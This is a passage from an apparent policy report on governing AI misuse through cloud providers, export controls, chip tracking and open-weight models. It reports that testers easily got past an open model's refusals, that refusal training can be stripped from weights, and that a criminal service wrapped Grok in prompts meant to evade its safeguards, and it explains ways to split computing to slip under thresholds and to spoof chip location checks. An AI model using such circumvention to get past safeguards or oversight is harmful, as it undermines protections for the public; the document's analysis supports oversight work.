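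Providers can also estimate how much computing a customer did without knowing what it was for, which Heim and colleagues call *compute accounting*. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator released in 2022, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in training. A customer who rents 10,000 of them for 100 days can perform at most about 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is below the 10²⁶ operations at which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government. But the customer may have rented more chips elsewhere, so providers would have to combine their records to catch someone who split the work.

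### Most misuse looks like any other small job

When a criminal uses Claude, the cloud company whose chips run it has Anthropic as its customer, not the criminal, and the criminal's requests are a minute part of Anthropic's traffic. Power use and chip-hours look the same whether the model is writing a phishing email or a party invitation. A cloud company that sells access to a model under its own account is better placed to detect and stop misuse, but it is then acting as a model provider.

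Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented chips deals directly with the compute provider. The provider might see one eight-chip server running a model for a few hours each evening. A university student or a small software company testing a chatbot would produce the same record. To tell these customers apart, the provider would have to read their prompts.

Some misuse leaves traces outside the model. A provider may notice a server scanning thousands of other computers, or hear from a victim that one of its addresses is the source of an attack. Amazon might have noticed that frkoo's ten servers were downloading 1.8 million apps. These methods are traditional ways of catching hackers and work equally well without AI. They don't help with a scam script, a fake nude or a question about toxins, because these don't produce unusual traffic.

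Heim and colleagues limit their proposals to the few companies able to develop or run leading models at scale, and deliberately leave out individuals and small businesses. Customer checks could still help after an attack if police traced it to a rented server and the provider could name the renter. But borrowed identities and stolen accounts weaken these checks, just as they weaken checks on API customers.

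### Objections and replies

Records of computing use can expose business secrets, because a competitor or government that knew when a company had started training could guess its plans. Heim and colleagues reply that the scheme would cover few customers, nearly all of them companies, whereas privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. Providers already hold most of the data and would usually share it only after a violation or a legal demand. This reply holds only while the threshold for coverage is high. Lowering it far enough to catch ordinary criminals would mean recording the activity of millions of private people to find a few offenders.

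Another difficulty is *confidential computing*, in which special hardware keeps data encrypted during processing so that even the machine's owner can't read it. It would prevent a provider from inspecting a customer's code, but it can't hide how many chips the customer rented or for how long. Heim and colleagues hope it could even help verification, for example by letting a customer prove that a model's training data contained no genetic sequences without showing the data to anyone. When they wrote, such proofs still needed considerable technical development.

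Heim and colleagues would apply the duties only to firms with enough chips for leading models, which exempts small providers that may not be able to afford careful checks. The relevant customers of the larger firms spend tens of millions of dollars or more on a job, and at that price a provider can investigate a customer's owners as thoroughly as a bank investigates a risky client. But a criminal refused by a large cloud would probably go to one of the exempt small hosts.

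Customers can also move to providers in countries without such rules, so Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential. The United States can partly work around this problem because providers all over the world want chips designed by American companies. The US government can, for example, set conditions on a Malaysian provider's next shipment of Nvidia chips. It has no such power over a provider that is content with the chips it has or can buy Chinese ones.

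### From customer checks to chip licences

For years, US export law did not restrict cloud services. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports. BIS concluded that its rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, and repeated that view in 2014.

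In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who trained highly capable models. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously, so the revocation removed only part of the proposal's legal basis. Because the proposal had its origin in efforts to stop hacking, it came closer to addressing ordinary misuse than the chip rules that followed.

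The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, but the government never enforced it and announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw it. A narrower rule from January 2026 returned to customer checks (Federal Register, 2026). It allows certain chip exports to China if, among other conditions, the buyer uses "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The buyer in China must therefore enforce American policy against its own customers, and it has little reason to do so beyond keeping its licence.

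### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended the general freedom to rent advanced chips remotely. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once and the public comments afterwards. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used its powers under a 2018 export law to skip the usual consultation. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. According to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said they had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written.

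Anyone who exports advanced AI chips or servers, or transfers them abroad, now needs a licence when all of these conditions hold:

1. The supplier has "knowledge" that the equipment will go into a data centre that provides computing power to certain foreign companies. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable.
2. The companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.
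3. The computing power provided exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of chip power on which US export controls are based.
4. The equipment is for something other than a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks products for an online shopper.

BIS decides licence applications case by case. The requirement applies whichever foreign country the data centre is in, so a supplier to a Norwegian provider with a large Chinese customer also needs a licence. The rule concerns equipment sent or transferred abroad, so it appears not to cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States.

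Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the 12 million limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which share resources and balance their workloads as a unified whole. So a provider can't avoid the rule by putting half of a customer's chips in a second building on the same network. Suppliers also can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign products that contain only a little American technology.

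If a data centre bought its chips for European customers and later gives a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions", which matters much more to providers that want more chips later.

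A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks smugglers are likely to divert them. Companies with American headquarters don't need this licence if their suppliers meet reporting requirements. Whether or not this exemption prevents any smuggling, it lets an American cloud company equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can.

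Comments are due by 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects for comment. The firm also says the rule's statements about whether earlier data-centre deals with Chinese customers were lawful can be contested.

### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. When a chip can handle several lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 TPP, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200, from the later Blackwell generation, has 36,000 to 40,000 TPP depending on the version, so 300 to 330 of them are enough.

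| Computing used | TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s | About 127,000 | About 1% |
| 2,048 H800s, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024 | About 32 million | 2.7 times |
| 100,000 H100s | About 1.6 billion | About 130 times |

The limit is strict compared with earlier policy. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have treated up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer as a low amount, although that allowance was meant for less sensitive buyers.

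A limit of about 760 H100s is low enough to block the training of a leading model. At full speed, 760 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and real training runs far below full speed. The limit does not block the training of some older or smaller models. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3 took about 2.8 million H800 chip-hours. Since an H800 has about the same total processing performance as an H100, a company staying just under the limit could do the same work in about five months.

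Distillation may need even less compute. Suppose the 151 million exchanges Alibaba-linked operators had with Claude averaged 2,000 tokens each, and the student model uses 50 billion parameters per token. Training operations are commonly estimated as six times the parameters times the tokens, or about 9 × 10²² here. At 40% of full speed, 760 H100s would finish one pass through the data in under four days. The copier would still need a capable model to start from, so the rule hinders distillation mainly by making that first model harder to train.

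Splitting the work across providers also weakens the limit. If a company rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers, no single data centre exceeds 12 million TPP. This setup is nearly useless for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it suits running a model, because different sites can answer different requests.

### What the rule can and can't do about misuse

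The rule aims to slow Chinese companies that want to train and run powerful models, partly because BIS fears military use and cyber-espionage. It does very little to stop the criminals described earlier. It doesn't cover a French-speaking hacker, and a scammer in China with one eight-chip server would reach only 1% of the limit. The rule could still reduce such misuse indirectly by delaying the Chinese open-weight models that some criminals use, but lawful users would have to wait for those models too.

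The rule has a better chance of working against its actual targets. Chinese developers who can't get enough chips at home depend on renting American ones, and a provider can't overlook a customer using a thousand of them. Identifying the customer is harder. BIS requires suppliers and data centres to look for direct and indirect ownership, but MiniMax's shell company concealed who was reselling Claude, and a similar company could rent chips. A provider may also find it hard to tell whether chips rented for an exempt recommender system are training a language model, and it has a commercial reason not to ask.

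Some suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Sellers of Nvidia chips have told *neoclouds*, small cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, that they will get no chips if they rent any capacity to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese university laboratory that wants 20 chips is therefore refused along with a company that wants 20,000, much as banks dropped whole categories of customers to save the cost of checking them.

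*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an assessment by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, finds that suppliers and lenders are pulling back from anything related to China. *SemiAnalysis* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a news summary of that article, reports that the firm counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. It adds that Nvidia reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that banks have put related loans on hold.

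These figures cover only about the first two weeks and measure lost business, not reduced harm. Some delayed contracts may resume once BIS grants licences. China's Commerce Ministry has also threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

The cancelled work may move elsewhere. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may train their models inside China and run them in overseas data centres. They already have some of the hardware. The firm estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China despite the export controls.

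Egan and Heim warned in 2023 that a complete ban on Chinese cloud access would lead China to rely on its own computing industry or find access elsewhere. They preferred customer checks with narrower bans on listed companies. The November rule is not a complete ban, but sellers who refuse all Chinese business are bringing it close to one. A Chinese developer that trains at home may lose months finding enough chips, but after that no foreign provider can measure or shut off its computing.

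## Chips: export controls, smuggling and unmonitored hardware

A government that doesn't trust foreign data centres to check their customers can control the supply of chips instead. Nvidia and a few mostly American rivals design the accelerators that most leading models run on, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of them. Someone also has to buy, ship and install each chip, whereas a stolen API key can be sent abroad in seconds.

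A seller soon loses track of a chip. In an interview for *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each sale is another opportunity to divert it. Factories outside the United States make most of the chips, so American police have little chance to intercept them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggling happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026).

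### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department has tightened and loosened its controls on AI chips several times:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The department restricted exports to China of all AI chips above certain performance limits |
| October 2023 | It tightened the limits and required licences for companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries, wherever they operate |
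| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule set up worldwide licensing, which the Trump administration said in May it would not enforce |
| April 2025 | Nvidia needed a licence to sell China the H20, a weaker chip it had designed to comply with the earlier limits; the government lifted this restriction in July |
| January 2026 | The department began to consider sales of the stronger H200 to China case by case |
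| November 2026 | It required licences for some data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and for chips sent to five countries with a high risk of smuggling |

The retreat from the Diffusion Rule caused confusion. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may have used that confusion to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 the department stated that the 2023 requirement had always covered such subsidiaries (law firm Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

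China's government now restricts some of the same trade. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

In December 2025 the Department of Justice announced the results of an investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100s and H200s. They falsified shipping papers, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. Prosecutors allege that another group obtained chips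 through buyers who posed as the real customers. Workers in American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and the paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts.

The research group Epoch AI tried to estimate the whole trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) measures chips in H100-equivalents, so that a chip with twice an H100's computing power counts as two. It approaches the total from two directions:

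1. Researchers listed the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. They discounted doubtful allegations and then allowed for schemes that nobody had discovered.
2. They multiplied the number of dealers selling restricted chips inside China, where such sales are legal, by the number of chips a dealer might sell in a year.

The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Combining them gives a median of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide largely because Epoch AI doesn't know whether investigators have found 10% of the smuggling or 80%. From Hsu's scheme, 1,776 chips are believed to have reached China, less than 0.3% of the combined median.

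Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found a much smaller route, in which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips by bundling them into larger contracts with little-known suppliers.

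If the median estimate is right, smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI puts those chips at about 3% of the world's stock, so China's whole supply would still be only about 9%. Smugglers also charge for the risk. In one case on Epoch AI's list, servers that the manufacturer sold for about $50 million fetched $103 million in China.

The three-month ban on the H20 gives a rough measure of how much blocked buyers turn to smuggled chips. Chinese buyers had legally imported almost $18 billion of H20s, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, since the chip's introduction in 2024. During the ban, smugglers reportedly sold more than $1 billion of other Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. The smuggled chips had about 6% of the value of the earlier H20 imports but 20% of the computing power, because smugglers brought in Nvidia's best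 chips instead of the weakened H20. Some of this smuggling would have happened without the ban, and H100-equivalents ignore the H20's large memory, which makes it better at running models than its computing power suggests.

### Nvidia and Megaspeed

The December hearing focused on Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Epoch AI cites reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's data centres accounted for about 86,000. The other 50,000 may be in China, or they may have been waiting for installation. Huang said data centres often keep computers in boxes for weeks or months.

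Huang told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and that Nvidia had complied with export law. But Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections. According to The Korea Times, Huang said Nvidia came to suspect that Megaspeed was unwilling to have every box inspected, and that Nvidia's chief lawyer then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. The Justice Department is still investigating. Huang also admitted to a relationship with a Megaspeed executive that he had not reported to Nvidia's board or the government.

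Nvidia could learn a lot about its customers by inspecting their data centres, but it makes money on a chip wherever the chip ends up. It has a commercial reason to check mainly because of the threat of prosecution or stricter rules. Since the November rule, that threat has led sellers of its chips to refuse even lawful Chinese business, so companies that may once have checked too little may now be too cautious.

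### Chips that report their location

Congress is considering whether to use the chips themselves to help enforce the controls. In *ping-based location verification*, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key stored inside it, so no other device can send it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but can't make it seem nearer. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip smuggled to Shenzhen would take at least 25 milliseconds to reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur.

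Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that ping-based location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China but not to identify a specific warehouse. Feldgoise and two colleagues compared pings with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. They recommend pings for general use and inspections for following up suspicious cases.

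The Chip Security Act, which would require such checks, was not law at the start of December 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March and that negotiators want to add it to the annual defence bill. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip bills for that package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The March version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose pings or accept periodic audits. Rehman objects that an operator who knows when an audit is coming can move the evidence.

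In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that chip tracking was feasible. They did not put this in writing. In late November Nvidia announced location checks for cloud companies outside the United States but gave no starting date.

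There are also objections to the idea itself:

- **Security holes.** Any feature that lets a distant server question a chip might give hackers a way in. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by a lobbying group, says the bill forbids kill switches. The wording it quotes says only that the bill doesn't require them, so a manufacturer could still add one.
- **Buyers' distrust.** Foreign customers may not want chips that report to an American company. In July 2025 Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). A buyer who fears tracking has another reason to choose Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips.
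- **Stolen keys.** A smuggler who extracts a chip's secret key can leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer the pings while the chip works in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising chips by tiny physical differences instead, which worked in small tests.
- **Chips already sold.** The bill covers chips exported after the requirement takes effect. It would do nothing about the hundreds of thousands already smuggled.

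Knowing where a chip is also doesn't identify who is using it. A chip that stays in Singapore can serve a company in Shanghai over the internet, and catching that still depends on the cloud provider's customer checks.

*Attestation* would go further by having the chip sign a statement describing the software it is running, which anyone with the matching public key can verify. Gomes suggests using this to log training runs and to limit how much computing a chip will do for unattested software. The proposal could help a regulator find a large secret training run, but it would be weak against everyday misuse, because knowing which model a chip is running doesn't reveal whether that model is writing a phishing email. Gomes accepts that older chips and civil liberties remain problems. The Chip Security Act does not require attestation of use.

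### Huawei and displacement between states

When a state loses access to foreign chips, it can smuggle them, rent them abroad or make its own. Huawei's chips are the main Chinese substitute. Its Ascend 910C has about 76% of an H100's computing power, while Nvidia's newer B200 has about 250%. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 of the 910C by the end of March 2026. That is about 690,000 H100-equivalents, roughly equal to the median estimate of the amount smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

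Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye estimated the Inner Mongolia site's electrical capacity from the size and number of cooling units in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest, has about 14 times as much computing power. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. China could still have a large total spread over many smaller sites, so this comparison is a better guide to the largest training runs than to the country's total computing power.

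Estimates of Huawei's output vary but are all low. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make only 1–2% as much as the United States in 2026. Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an accelerator's processor. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's lead in this memory will shrink from 73 times to 11 times between 2026 and 2028, while its lead in computing power per gigabyte will grow from almost 3 times to 9 times. Multiplied together, these figures imply that Nvidia's overall lead will only halve.

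SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that using Huawei's chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that most of the company's requests were still running on Western hardware. Running a finished model on Chinese chips is easier than training one. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

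### Do controls speed up substitutes or delay them?

One argument against export controls is that they speed up the development of substitutes. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to accept slower ones with less mature software. When the United States cuts it off, Huawei gains a customer whose purchases help fund its next chip and who reports faults in the current one. Developers short of chips also learn to do more with less computing power. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that such adaptation, together with weak enforcement and a growing grey market, has already undermined the belief that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

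The case for delay is that money and customers alone can't quickly give China advanced memory or chipmaking machines, which the United States and its allies also restrict. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. By this argument, loosening the controls would help Chinese AI developers far more than it would hurt Huawei.

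The two sides mostly disagree about what China would do if it could buy freely. If controls were the main reason for its drive towards self-sufficiency, relaxing them should have weakened that drive. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) found no sign that permission to buy H200s was altering China's plans, and Beijing's own limits on imports fit that finding. But the permission came more than three years after the first controls, which may already have convinced Beijing that American supply was unreliable, so the drive they created could continue after they were relaxed.

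Both arguments can therefore be right. Controls have probably strengthened China's wish to make its own chips, but for now a shortage of memory and manufacturing equipment keeps it from making enough of them. The delay is a real but temporary benefit, and it mainly affects large developers.

### What fits on a private computer

Whether somebody can run an open-weight model unobserved depends first on memory. The computer has to hold the model's parameters, and the space they need is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used for each. Developers usually publish parameters at 8 or 16 bits (one or two bytes). Users can round them to 4 bits, or half a byte, usually with a modest loss of quality. A model with 20 billion parameters then takes 20 billion × 0.5 bytes, or 10 gigabytes:

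| Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 10 GB | A good laptop or a 16 GB graphics card |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | One H100 (80 GB), or a high-end desktop with 128 GB of shared memory |
| 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | A server with eight H200s (1,128 GB) |
| 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | Two such servers |

A model also needs working memory to keep track of the conversation, and the amount grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. A 16 GB card therefore has ample memory for the smallest model in the table, but a 10 GB card doesn't have enough.

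Gomes notes that programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already let people run compressed models on consumer hardware. Outsiders can't observe this use, and rules on accelerators don't cover laptops.

Most people who want to use the largest models will rent servers, so a compute provider can still cut off those who misuse them if it recognises the misuse among its other small jobs.

Renting is a convenience more than a necessity, though, because the largest models can run slowly on cheaper memory. Many of them use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model with 1.6 trillion parameters uses 50 billion at a time, so it has to read 25 GB from memory for every token it writes. The speed then depends on how fast the computer can read (the figures are illustrative):

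| Where the parameters are stored | Reading speed | Tokens a second | Time for a 1,000-word answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory in a workstation with 1 TB | 250 GB a second | 10 | About 2 minutes |
| A fast solid-state drive | 10 GB a second | 0.4 | Almost an hour |

Compute providers have more power over misuse that needs volume, such as automated hacking, than over misuse that needs a single good answer. Someone with one dangerous question about a toxin can wait an hour for the answer, but a group running agents against hundreds of companies can't wait that long for each one. If its agents have to write 10 million tokens, the workstation would need almost 12 days, while a rented server writing 500 tokens a second for many agents at once would finish in under six hours.

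### Training and running models across many computers

Developers who pool computers in different places might not need a host at all. Ordinary training keeps thousands of chips in one building because they have to combine their results after every small step. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer methods that combine results far less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data for many steps. The sites then combine their changes into one model and start the next round. This can cut communication by a factor of up to 500.

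The saving makes ordinary internet connections usable. A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at four bytes each, takes up 40 GB. Sending that over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than five minutes, which is too long to do after every training step. Prime Intellect, a company that trained a model of about that size called INTELLECT-1 on chips on several continents, combined the results only once every 38 minutes.

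In *distributed* training, one company coordinates several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. A developer could use this method to split a job among providers so that none of them notices its size. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected providers could also train across them more easily, because the five groups would no longer need to exchange data constantly. In *decentralised* training, volunteers contribute chips and no central company is in charge, so a government has nobody it can order to stop.

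By mid-2025 decentralised training was still well behind. Its models scored lower on tests than others of similar size, and no project had fully removed central control. Kryś and colleagues also stress that the new methods change where the computing happens without reducing how much of it a developer needs. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls to remain relevant.

Most misusers don't need to train a model because they can download one. It would be more useful to them to split a large trained model across many home computers. An 800 GB model needs at least 34 graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each, and every token has to pass through all of them in turn. If each transfer over the internet takes 50 milliseconds, one token takes 1.7 seconds and a 1,000-word answer takes about 37 minutes. That is slower than a single well-equipped workstation, and the strangers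 who own the other computers might be able to work out what the misuser asked.

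## Whether pressure moves users to open-weight models

Someone who loses access to a hosted model can download an open-weight one and continue without any provider seeing the work. Blocking moves users to open-weight models only if those models are good enough to be worth the trouble and blocked users adopt them because of the block. Researchers have measured how good the models are but know much less about who switches and why, though critics and supporters of AI restrictions often treat the shift as an established pattern.

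### How far behind the open models are

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with hosted models released months earlier. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need deep expertise. It also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

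| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closest match on the short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| Closest match on the simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5, released less than 7 months earlier | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Cost per short task that both models always solved | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |
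| Cost of one long attack run | $46, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $1.19, against $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 |

AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in hacking. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The cost figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other companies, so a real user's bill could differ.

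The open models did worse on the long attack. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't keep a long plan going. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. Those networks also have no defenders watching for intruders, so a real attack on a well-defended company would be harder for every model.

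*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a larger model that Moonshot AI announced on 16 July. K3 completed the simulated company attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest hosted models succeeded six or seven times. The testers also tried the models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The best hosted models gained full control of the program on about 20 of them, and K3 on none.

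The testers had turned off the hosted models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Someone trying to misuse a hosted model has to get past those safeguards, so its practical advantage over an unguarded open model is smaller than the measured gap. For some requests, the open model may already be the better tool.

Other estimates of the lag are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives 5.7 months for hacking, based on a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the lag in general ability between four and eight months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) quotes a wider range of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, which Epoch AI measured in 2024.

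The faster the best models improve, the larger the gap in ability that a lag of a few months represents. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the best models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four months behind could handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader's, and a model seven months behind could handle tasks about 36% as long. At AISI's previous estimate of a doubling every eight months, those figures would be 71% and 55%. So a lag can shrink in months while the difference in ability stays the same or grows. The measurement predates several strong hosted models, and AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

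V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI's testers got past the refusals with little effort. AISI adds that people who have a model's weights can often easily undo its refusal training.

A hacker can therefore get an unsupervised model as capable as last winter's best. AISI tested only hacking, so the figures don't show how large the lag is in biology. The lag hardly matters for scam messages or fake nudes, because a modest model is good enough.

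### Which models criminals choose

*Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of attackers' AI use by Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, describes one attacker who abandoned a censored model and turned elsewhere. OpenAI's account of the campaign against Japan's prime minister is a partial example, because the operators were running Chinese models on local machines as well as asking ChatGPT for help. But they had assembled these tools for the campaign as a whole, and nothing in the account links the local models to ChatGPT's refusal.

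Criminal forums advertise many supposedly unrestricted models, but the advertisements don't reliably show which model a service uses. The security company Cato Networks examined two services sold under the name WormGPT and reported in 2025 that one ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French developer Mistral. The other sent its customers' requests to Grok, a hosted model, with instructions meant to get around Grok's safeguards. A count of advertisements for "uncensored" models would have wrongly recorded the second service as a move away from hosted models.

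Other evidence suggests that hosted models remain popular with intruders. The security company CrowdStrike found in October 2026 that four groups used mostly Claude and some DeepSeek. DeepSeek sells a hosted service as well as publishing its weights, so these groups may not have run the model themselves.

The novice who breached 14 companies also relied on hosted products, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Fadilpašić reports that researchers at OALABS recovered the attacker's entire working directory, including logs that revealed the person's identity and location in Addis Ababa. The case is unusually informative because a complete directory would probably have contained traces of any local model too, whereas a provider sees only what happens on its own service. But it is only one case, and a novice whose logs reveal their identity is not typical of the people most likely to hide.

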